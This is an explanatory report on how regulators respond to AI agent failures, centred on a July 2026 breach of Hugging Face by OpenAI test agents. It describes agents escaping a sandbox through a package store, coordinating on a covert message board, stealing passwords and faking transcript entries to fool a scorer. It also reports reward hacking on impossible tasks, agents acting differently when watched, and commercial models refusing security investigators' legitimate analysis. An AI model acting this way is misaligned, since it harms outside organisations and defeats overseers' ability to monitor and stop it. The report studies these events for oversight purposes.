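# What regulators demand of AI agents after a first serious incident: assurance, logging and override

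## AI agents, regulators and the meaning of assurance

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking a series of actions with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to write software, handle customer requests and look for weaknesses in computer systems. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems. Regulators, prosecutors and legislators then pressed for records, outside checks, reports of serious failures and a dependable way to shut an agent down. Most of these demands are older than AI. Their terms come largely from accountancy and the engineering of other machines, and need some explanation before they can be applied to agents.

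### What an AI agent is

An online shop might give an agent access to its code and to the cloud account through which the shop rents its web servers. An engineer tells the agent that the checkout page is slow and asks it to fix the problem. The agent reads the code, finds the slowest database queries, changes a setting, runs the tests, puts the new version live and times the page again. If the page is still slow, it tries something else. The engineer may be away while the agent does this. A chatbot built on the same model would have written advice and left the engineer to decide whether to act on it.

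Four UK regulators, for competition, financial services, personal data and communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) classes a system that only searches the web for an answer as an assistant. An agent uses what it finds in a repeated cycle of planning and acting, and often calls on other software to finish a task of several steps.

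*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites a finding that no clear legal definition of an AI agent existed at the end of 2025. Singapore's official framework for agents states that there is no consensus on a definition and instead lists common features of agents, which plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets.

The length of time an agent works alone has grown quickly. In March 2026 the DRCF described most agents in use as closely supervised and limited to tasks with few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. By September the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was describing to Parliament incidents from that summer in which operators gave an agent a task and left it alone for hours or days to determine how to do it (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The minister also cited tests by the government's AI Security Institute,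 which found that the length of the cybersecurity tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown about fivefold a year, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend.

Long unsupervised runs matter because mistakes build on one another. An engineer interviewed for TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) described an agent that tries to revive a failing service, gets the first step wrong and makes the problem worse with each further repair. In the shop, the agent might blame an overloaded server, restart it during a sale, and then treat the failed payments as a new fault to fix.

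### Developer and deployer

The developer is the company that builds and trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent and gives it its permissions, here the shop. Often a third firm sells the deployer a finished product that contains the developer's model. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on the subject, assigns separate duties to all three. The Act calls the developer the model provider and the third firm the system provider, and it also uses the term deployer.

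The split matters because neither side knows enough alone. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that developers understand the model better, while firms further down the chain understand the setting in which it works. A developer may know how often its model deletes files without being asked, but it can't know that a particular shop keeps its only backup in the same cloud account. The shop knows this but can't see inside the model. A single company can also hold both roles, as OpenAI did in July 2026, when it ran its own models with permissions it had set.

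### Logs, overrides and stop controls

A log is a time-stamped record of what an agent did, under whose authority and with what result. In the shop, one entry might show that at 14:02 the agent, working on the checkout task under the engineer's account, raised the memory limit of a database and that the change succeeded. After a failure, the log helps someone work out which of four hundred changes broke the payments and whether the agent or a colleague made it, but it does not prevent the failure. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed the second question in its August 2026 advice on agents, which, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, recommended logging and monitoring, together with measures that tie each action to a particular system or user.

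Human override is a supervisor's ability to correct an agent or take over from it while it is running. For example, an engineer sees that an agent making a repair is about to move the customer database to a cheaper server, cancels the move and finishes the repair by hand. To do this, the engineer must be watching, understand what the agent is doing and have time to act.

A stop control, often called a kill switch, halts the agent or cuts its access. Someone at the shop can press a button to cancel the agent's passwords to the cloud account, or the shop can set a limit in advance that ends access automatically if the agent deletes five servers in an hour. Pressing the button requires far less understanding than taking over the agent's work. However, the work stops wherever it was, perhaps with half the customer records on one server and half on another. Both the switch and the log must be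 outside the agent's permissions, because an agent with full control of the cloud account could otherwise alter either one during an ordinary clean-up.

European law also distinguishes override from stop control. Article 14 of the AI Act, on the human oversight of high-risk systems, requires that a supervisor be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. It separately requires a stop button or similar means of halting the system in a safe state. It is doubtful that a person can override an agent's output at the speed the agent works. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the conclusion of a 2025 research seminar that real-time oversight of highly autonomous systems "may be infeasible", and that researchers should work on limits which people set before the agent starts. For example, the DRCF suggests clear thresholds at which an agent must wait for human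 approval. The shop could let the agent change settings freely but require approval before it deletes anything.

### Why a developer's own test is not yet assurance

Assurance concerns the evidence that these arrangements work. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word to accountancy and divides the process into measuring, evaluating and communicating. An examiner of the shop's agent might run it a thousand times on a copy of the cloud account and count how often it deletes a backup without permission (measuring). The examiner then compares the count with a stated requirement, such as no unauthorised deletions (evaluating), and reports the result to the people who will rely on it (communicating). According to the guidance, a process without standards provides advice rather than assurance.

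The assurance demanded after the summer's incidents is evidence, checked by someone other than the builder, that a system meets stated safety requirements. Setting out the government's plans to Parliament in October, Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, "We cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies". British officials also use the term more loosely. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists firms developing AI among those who can do assurance work, so a developer can assure its own product.

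Developers' tests can be very good, because nobody else has the same access to the model and few outsiders have the same skill. But the developer picks the test, sets the pass mark, chooses what to publish and loses money if the result is bad, so readers can't tell a demanding test from a lenient one. The developer also tests the model in its own laboratory with its own tools, while the shop's agent has different tools and a different cloud account. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only in such a setting.

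An outside examiner removes the conflict of interest but leaves other problems. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer interviewed for the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, said that the public institutions responsible for safety lack the developers' technical expertise and their view of what happens inside the models. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently otherwise. That would undermine an outsider's test as much as an insider's. The AI Security Institute, which is as independent as any tester in Britain, was among the bodies that reported an incident in the summer of 2026. The case for outside checking is still strong, but more because outsiders can be candid than because they have a better way of measuring.

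### What a public authority can do after a failure

In rough order from mild to strong, an authority can ask questions, demand records, issue guidance, order a system stopped, impose a fine, make a rule or seek a new statute. It needs no new law to ask questions or issue guidance. To demand records, stop a system, impose a fine or make a rule, it needs a power that a legislature has already granted, and that power often covers only some uses of AI agents.

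A company can answer a regulator's questions late or not at all. In November 2026 the four DRCF regulators sent ministers a joint letter setting out what they expect of firms bringing personal AI agents to market (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

Refusing a regulator's demand for records, unlike declining to answer a question, has legal consequences. Under existing law, the UK's data protection regulator can serve a formal notice for information on a company that handles personal data, and the European Commission can require documents from providers of general-purpose AI models. An authority with no such power over a company has to rely on voluntary cooperation.

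Guidance tells firms how a regulator interprets existing law. In November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that technology companies could come under financial regulation as their agents become able to arrange loans, make payments or take investment decisions for consumers. The FCA and its three partners in the DRCF had already taken a common position in October in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which describes how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents. Voluntary standards serve a similar purpose but carry less authority. The US standards body NIST has begun a voluntary standards programme, which it introduced in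 *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

A stop order is an authority's instruction to suspend, ground, withdraw or recall a system. A stop control is the mechanism that halts the system, and an order achieves little if the company has no working control. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it or take it off the market. Britain seems to have no equivalent power specific to AI. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, which suggests that ministers do not clearly have them already.

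A regulator can fine a company only for breaching a duty that existed at the time, however serious the failure. The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The reach of existing duties is therefore important, but it is patchy. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists at least five EU and UK frameworks that may bind an agent's providers and deployers, depending on what the agent does, where it operates and who uses it. If the shop's agent publishes customers' addresses, the data protection regulator can investigate, order changes and impose fines. If the agent wipes the shop's product photographs by a similar mistake, quite possibly no authority can act. The AI Act does not close this gap. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, according to Gardhouse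 and colleagues, but most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider intends it for, so an agent for general office work may not qualify.

Rules and statutes can fill such gaps, but slowly. A regulator or minister usually consults before making a rule, and if the legislature has not delegated the power to make it, a statute has to come first. The British government is trying to use both a statute and rules made under it, through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A week earlier, Narayan had told Parliament that the government was also considering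 how organisations might report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. "We will legislate wherever necessary", the minister added in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The EU's AI Act suggests how long legislation can take. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, but legislators have since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some types and August 2028 for others.

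### Why aviation, road transport and finance

People who argue about rules for AI agents usually draw comparisons with aviation, self-driving cars and share trading, because all three handed fast decisions to machines, had public failures and were given new rules afterwards. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft, and the US Congress tightened the law on certifying new designs. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and three years later the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, and regulators then introduced automatic pauses in the trading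 of single shares. The authorities in aviation and finance already licensed the companies concerned before these failures, whereas an AI developer in Britain or the United States needed no licence to release a model in July 2026.

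## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. Nobody had instructed them to attack it. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

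Hugging Face published a detailed timeline in late July, reconstructed partly from the agents' own logs. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, reported on their six days of work at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own account is almost the only evidence for the warnings before 7 July.

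### The test

OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist with long tasks and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack.

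OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work because it wanted to find the limits of what the models could do. A sandbox, or sealed environment, was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. But the agents could still fetch software packages from an internal store run by OpenAI, and they escaped the sandbox through it.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents given such tasks looked for other ways to pass. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

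### Warnings from May to July

The behaviour behind the breach first appeared in May, during training. On 8 May an agent received a task that depended on files on the internet that it had no permitted way to reach, so it attacked the software store to try to get them. The attack failed, but the agent left a file in the store. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note in the store asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, turning the store into a message board that OpenAI had never intended. By 26 May agents had also used the store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

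The board was still in use when OpenAI trained the research model that later drove the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of that training to 11 June, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI found afterwards that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting results by probing the systems around it, and that this probing became more common over the course of one training run.

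On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network and raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The test ran for another week, until late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the store and put it out of service.

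OpenAI reacted much more strongly to the outage than to the alert. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and over the next day blocked the flaw the agents had used. The 27 June responders had identified the message board, but OpenAI's report states that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of it or see why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

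These decisions would have looked better at the time than they do now, because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test and all leading models sometimes cheat. But OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Its engineers had repaired one flaw and restarted the tests with a fresh copy of the same store, and the agents soon found another.

### The intrusion

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. By the evening of 8 July, some had found a new way to leave messages in the store. Within three hours of the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. The agents assigned one another work, and some persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks to gain information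 for the group.

Agents also regained access to the internet on 8 July. Two days later, one of them found Hugging Face users' working passwords exposed online and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to release private files. By that afternoon, another agent was running its own commands on the servers. More than 90% of the agents then active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part in all. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

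*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary of Hugging Face's timeline that reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The total covers only actions that investigators could recover, including preparations outside Hugging Face's systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes 7,677 actions, or 44%, to 11 July alone.

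Nobody at OpenAI knew an attack was under way. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, since there was no sign that they had all used up their budgets at once. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

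Hugging Face inferred from the logs that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI's report gives much the same motive. The outside researchers concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

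On this reading, the attack was part of an effort to hide cheating, so it matters how the agents treated their own records. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. These entries showed either a different command from the one the agent had run or a false result. All the cases they found were small trials, and in their written reasoning the agents wrote about deceiving the scorer, never people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the outside findings unless the monitors read a different record from the transcripts the researchers were given.

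The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and their written reasoning acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, so they had not simply misunderstood the task. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact wording of those instructions. The researchers had far too much material to read by hand, so they analysed it with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them, which weakens the findings about motive.

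*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that some critics see the summer's incidents as little more than poor security. There is good evidence for that view in this breach. OpenAI had given many agents the same password to the store, and an old configuration error at Hugging Face had given one internal account far more power than it needed. But those lapses do not explain why the agents looked for a way out, or how they found several flaws in the store's software that its maker did not know about.

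OpenAI stresses that the agents ran without the safeguards in its products. In experiments after the breach, adding the instructions and software used with its commercial models made agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise surrounding systems. This is reassuring about the agents that customers use, but less so about tests like ExploitGym, which OpenAI deliberately ran without those safeguards.

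### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

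OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, this time about agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face passwords in files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

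OpenAI would therefore probably have found the stolen passwords even if Hugging Face had published nothing, but it would have found them more than a week after the agents first used them. Shutting down the models also took time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July.

### Harm done and not done

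According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Hugging Face said the only customer content they opened was five datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. It found no tampering with the public models, datasets or software packages that other developers rely on.

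The agents also used a customer's account at a storage service, which OpenAI has not named, to hold stolen material. They took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal, but did not breach Modal itself. They also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's customers lost no data or service.

The agents did modest damage for an intrusion this deep. They changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a further change, which never went into use. An intruder who wanted to cause harm could have used the same access to try to plant malicious code in software that thousands of other companies download.

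### Other incidents that came to light

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Other developers made disclosures over the following two months. Most of the events turned out to be older than the Hugging Face breach:

- **April 2026:** the earliest of the incidents in which Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, after checking more than 141,000 test runs. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports.
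- **May 2026:** OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI did not disclose this at the time, according to Willison.
- **May 2026:** Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test, by guessing passwords or using ones it found online. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal.
- **18 June 2026:** an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September and said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.
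- **July 2026:** the UK's AI Security Institute had an incident during a test of its own.

The causes differed. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test connected. The models treated real organisations as part of the exercise, and The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing* notes that Anthropic found no evidence that they tried to escape. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. The same outside firm, Irregular, was running the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, so these incidents are weaker evidence of a general tendency in AI models than the same number of unrelated incidents would be.

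### Whether it was the first

Sources differ on what made the breach a first. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) goes further, calling it the "first publicly documented autonomous AI attack". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasts it with earlier attacks that used AI to generate code, write phishing emails or automate individual tasks. According to Hugging Face, an autonomous system of agents carried out this intrusion from start to finish.

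Agents had caused damage before. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, despite an instruction to change nothing. In April 2026 another agent deleted data at PocketOS, also a software company. In both cases the agent was working for the business whose data it destroyed and did not break into anyone else's systems. METR had also collected 44 cases of agents that defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

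The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is a closer match. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Schneier suggests an older parallel, the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet. That was an accident on a larger scale, though the worm could only repeat the few methods its author had programmed.

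The incidents of April, May and June 2026 are the main reason to doubt that the Hugging Face breach was the first serious incident. In each, agents got into outsiders' systems without their consent, and no person had ordered the attack. The Hugging Face breach was the first such case to become widely known, and still seems to be the first in which hundreds of agents worked together. It is also unusually well documented, because Hugging Face and OpenAI each published a detailed account. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem in May, June and early July, so regulators could ask about specific decisions, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue.

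## How an accident turns into regulation

Political scientists have tried since the 1980s to explain why some accidents change the law and others don't. Their findings would have predicted the months after the July 2026 breach fairly well. Officials sent letters and subpoenas within weeks and legislators wrote many bills, but very little new law had resulted by early December.

### What counts as a focusing event

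A focusing event is a sudden, visible, harmful event that puts a problem before the public and policymakers at the same time. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined the term in 1984. He thought problems often need "a little push" before people in government attend to them, such as a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. Birkland, the political scientist who has done most to make the idea measurable, argued in a 2018 workshop paper that Kingdon's version was too broad.

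*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) splits Thomas Birkland's 1997 definition of a focusing event into four tests. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or reveal that harm is possible. The harm must be concentrated on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention they will attract. An air crash usually passes all four tests. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not, because it spread worldwide, it built up over weeks, and American officials knew of it before most of the public did.

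The July 2026 breach passes most of these tests. It was sudden for everyone except the OpenAI staff who had seen warnings since May. It did modest damage but showed that much worse was possible, and it affected an identifiable community, the developers who rely on Hugging Face. Hugging Face told law enforcement before it told the public, though most officials probably learned of the attack from the announcements of 16 and 21 July.

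Unlike an accident, a trend has no single date. Kingdon would have called the AI Security Institute's figures on the growing length of AI tasks an indicator. The line between indicators and sudden events can blur, though. DeLeo and colleagues point out that case counts in the 2014 Ebola epidemic rose so fast that they drew attention much as a sudden disaster would.

In a scandal, the news is that someone behaved badly or hid something, and it can break years after the event. The Australian prime minister's complaint about OpenAI's late disclosure is an example. People respond to a hazard by asking for safety rules, but to a scandal by asking for punishment and a duty to disclose. The July 2026 breach had elements of both a hazard and a scandal.

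A near miss does no serious harm, so people outside the organisation rarely hear of it. One that became public would meet Birkland's definition, which includes events that only reveal a possible harm. OpenAI's alert of 27 June stayed inside the company and had no political effect.

### Why attention is not enough

Kingdon thought a government acts only when three things come together. Policymakers must recognise a problem, somebody must have a worked-out proposal, and the politics must be favourable, which depends on who holds office, what interest groups want and how politicians read the public mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to an earlier theory in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently of one another and combine unpredictably. In this view, many people start with a solution and wait for a problem to attach it to.

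When the three meet, Kingdon says, a window opens. It closes once the public and the press move on, often before anyone can draft a complicated law, so a proposal that already exists has a large advantage. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation. The spill broke the deadlock, according to DeLeo and colleagues, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990.

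In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a less flattering account of these surges of attention. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example. A much-reported accident is easy to recall, so more people express alarm, reporters write more about it, and the danger seems more likely still, even though the danger itself has not changed. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade. Concern for reputation strengthens it, because doubters keep quiet to avoid seeming callous and their silence looks like agreement. One of their main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s helped to bring about an expensive federal clean-up law, although, as they read the evidence, scientists never firmly established that residents' health had been damaged.

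Justified alarm spreads in the same way as mistaken alarm, which is a problem for the theory. Telling them apart requires evidence about the danger that doesn't depend on the coverage. In 2026 that evidence was mixed. Several of the intrusions reported after 21 July dated from the spring, so the run of news made the behaviour look newer than it was. But the intrusions were real, and some of the victims hadn't noticed them, which is a reason for more concern.

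### How often disasters lead to law

Researchers find the effect of disasters most easily in discussion, less easily in bills and least easily in protective laws. They have counted different things, and no study gives a simple percentage of disasters that lead to legislation.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His "Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting" (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field, and that interest groups often try to widen or contain the debate afterwards. DeLeo and colleagues measured attention more directly by counting mentions of new diseases in the *New York Times* and in the record of speeches in Congress over 103 quarters, from 1995 to 2020. For outbreaks other than COVID-19, a rise of about 39,500 cases was associated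 with roughly 48% more newspaper stories and 26% more entries in the congressional record.

Congress also passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020. All paid for relief, testing or care, or loosened the terms of existing programmes, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. Five months is too short a time to expect preventive laws, but the pattern shows that a law passed after a disaster is not necessarily a safety measure.

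Mass shootings in the United States allow a better test, because only some states have one in a given year. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, compared how legislation changed in states with and without one. Their data, which Poliquin described in The Conversation, covered all 50 states from 1990 to 2014 and included more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 laws. A mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills in the state by 15% over the following year. It had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun control, but where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened gun control doubled. The comparison leaves out the reactions of states to shootings elsewhere, so it probably understates the total effect.

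Gun control is an unusually bitter subject, so the result may not carry over to AI. But politicians and lobbyists probably also use AI accidents to argue for what they already wanted. Hugging Face's investigators had relied on a freely downloadable Chinese model. OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues* reports that in late July, Nvidia and other technology companies started a safety initiative for such models. The accident could support either of two open letters from the same period described in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, one on the importance of open models and the other calling for controls on the pace of AI development.

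The broadest study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), examined 10,976 natural hazard events in 85 countries over eight years. After allowing for differences such as income, it found that neither the number of events a country had suffered nor their severity, measured in deaths, economic losses and people affected, was generally associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) adds that neither a country's level of development nor the type of disaster made a difference. This is strong evidence against the idea that governments learn automatically from disasters, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because natural hazards have no manufacturer that prosecutors can subpoena.

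In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues studied crises closer in kind to the July 2026 breach: oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in industrialised democracies. Government responses ranged from cosmetic gestures that hid inaction to new transparency rules, reorganised agencies and tighter standards. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), treats the claim that crises spur regulation as a common observation with a long literature behind it. The book is good on how responses differ, but it can't show how often an accident leads to a rule, because the editors chose major crises, and a crisis that had no political effect is unlikely to be remembered as major.

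Repetition seems to matter more than the size of any one event. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which accumulated experience of the same problem opened a window for policy change, while single events tended not to. On that evidence, the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google in the two months after 21 July, and the Australian case, may have done as much to keep AI agents on the agenda as the breach did.

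### The usual order of response

None of these authors gives a timetable, but a rough one follows from what each kind of response requires. An official can open an inquiry with a letter. A stop order is just as quick if a statute already allows it. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash in March 2019, and the United States did so two days later. A voluntary pledge needs only the companies' agreement, and guidance needs no new power. A rule usually has to wait for a consultation, and a statute needs a majority in the legislature. Congress tightened the law on certifying aircraft in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash.

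The expected responses, from fastest to slowest, are an inquiry, a stop order, a voluntary pledge, guidance, a rule and a statute. No step depends on the one before, and legislators can act sooner when they agree. The first American COVID-19 law took two days from introduction to signature in March 2020, although it spent public money and put no new duties on an industry.

### Two rules after the flash crash

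The stock market collapse of 6 May 2010 is a good comparison because regulators adopted one rule on automated trading almost immediately afterward and abandoned another ten years later.

On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. If the price of a large company's shares moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in them stopped for five minutes. The SEC and the derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), did not publish their full report on the causes until 30 September. The SEC could act before the inquiry ended because the exchanges had proposed the rule and the SEC already had the power to approve exchanges' rules. It also helped that the idea was familiar, as exchanges had adopted market-wide pauses after the crash of October 1987.

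The CFTC took much longer. In September 2013 it asked for views on controls for automated trading, and in November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading. The rule would have required trading firms to apply limits to orders before they reached the market, test and monitor their algorithms, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. It would also have required some firms to register with the CFTC for the first time. The most disputed clause required firms to keep their source code and show it to the CFTC or the Department of Justice on request, without a subpoena. The firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that government computers were not secure enough to hold it.

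In November 2016 the CFTC narrowed the proposal to cover only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day, and to require staff to get a subpoena or the commissioners' approval to see source code. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo still voted against it, and he became acting chairman in January 2017 after the change of president. The CFTC never held a final vote on the regulation and withdrew it in June 2020. That December it adopted three short principles that bind the exchanges and let them decide what to require of trading firms.

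Kingdon's account fits both cases. Regulators introduced the pauses while the crash was still news, with a familiar design and the industry's support. Regulation Automated Trading was proposed five and a half years after the crash with a clause that the industry would not accept, and then the politics changed. It may also have been withdrawn because exchanges and trading firms had by then built many of the same controls themselves, as supporters of the withdrawal argued. Both explanations are probably true, but a single case can't show how much each contributed.

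### Official reactions since July 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, the main official reactions came in this order:

- On 3 August, 13 days later, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach. All were Republicans, according to Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.
- On 20 August Alabama's attorney general issued the first subpoena, as Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, records. The public announcement, Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), followed on 24 August.
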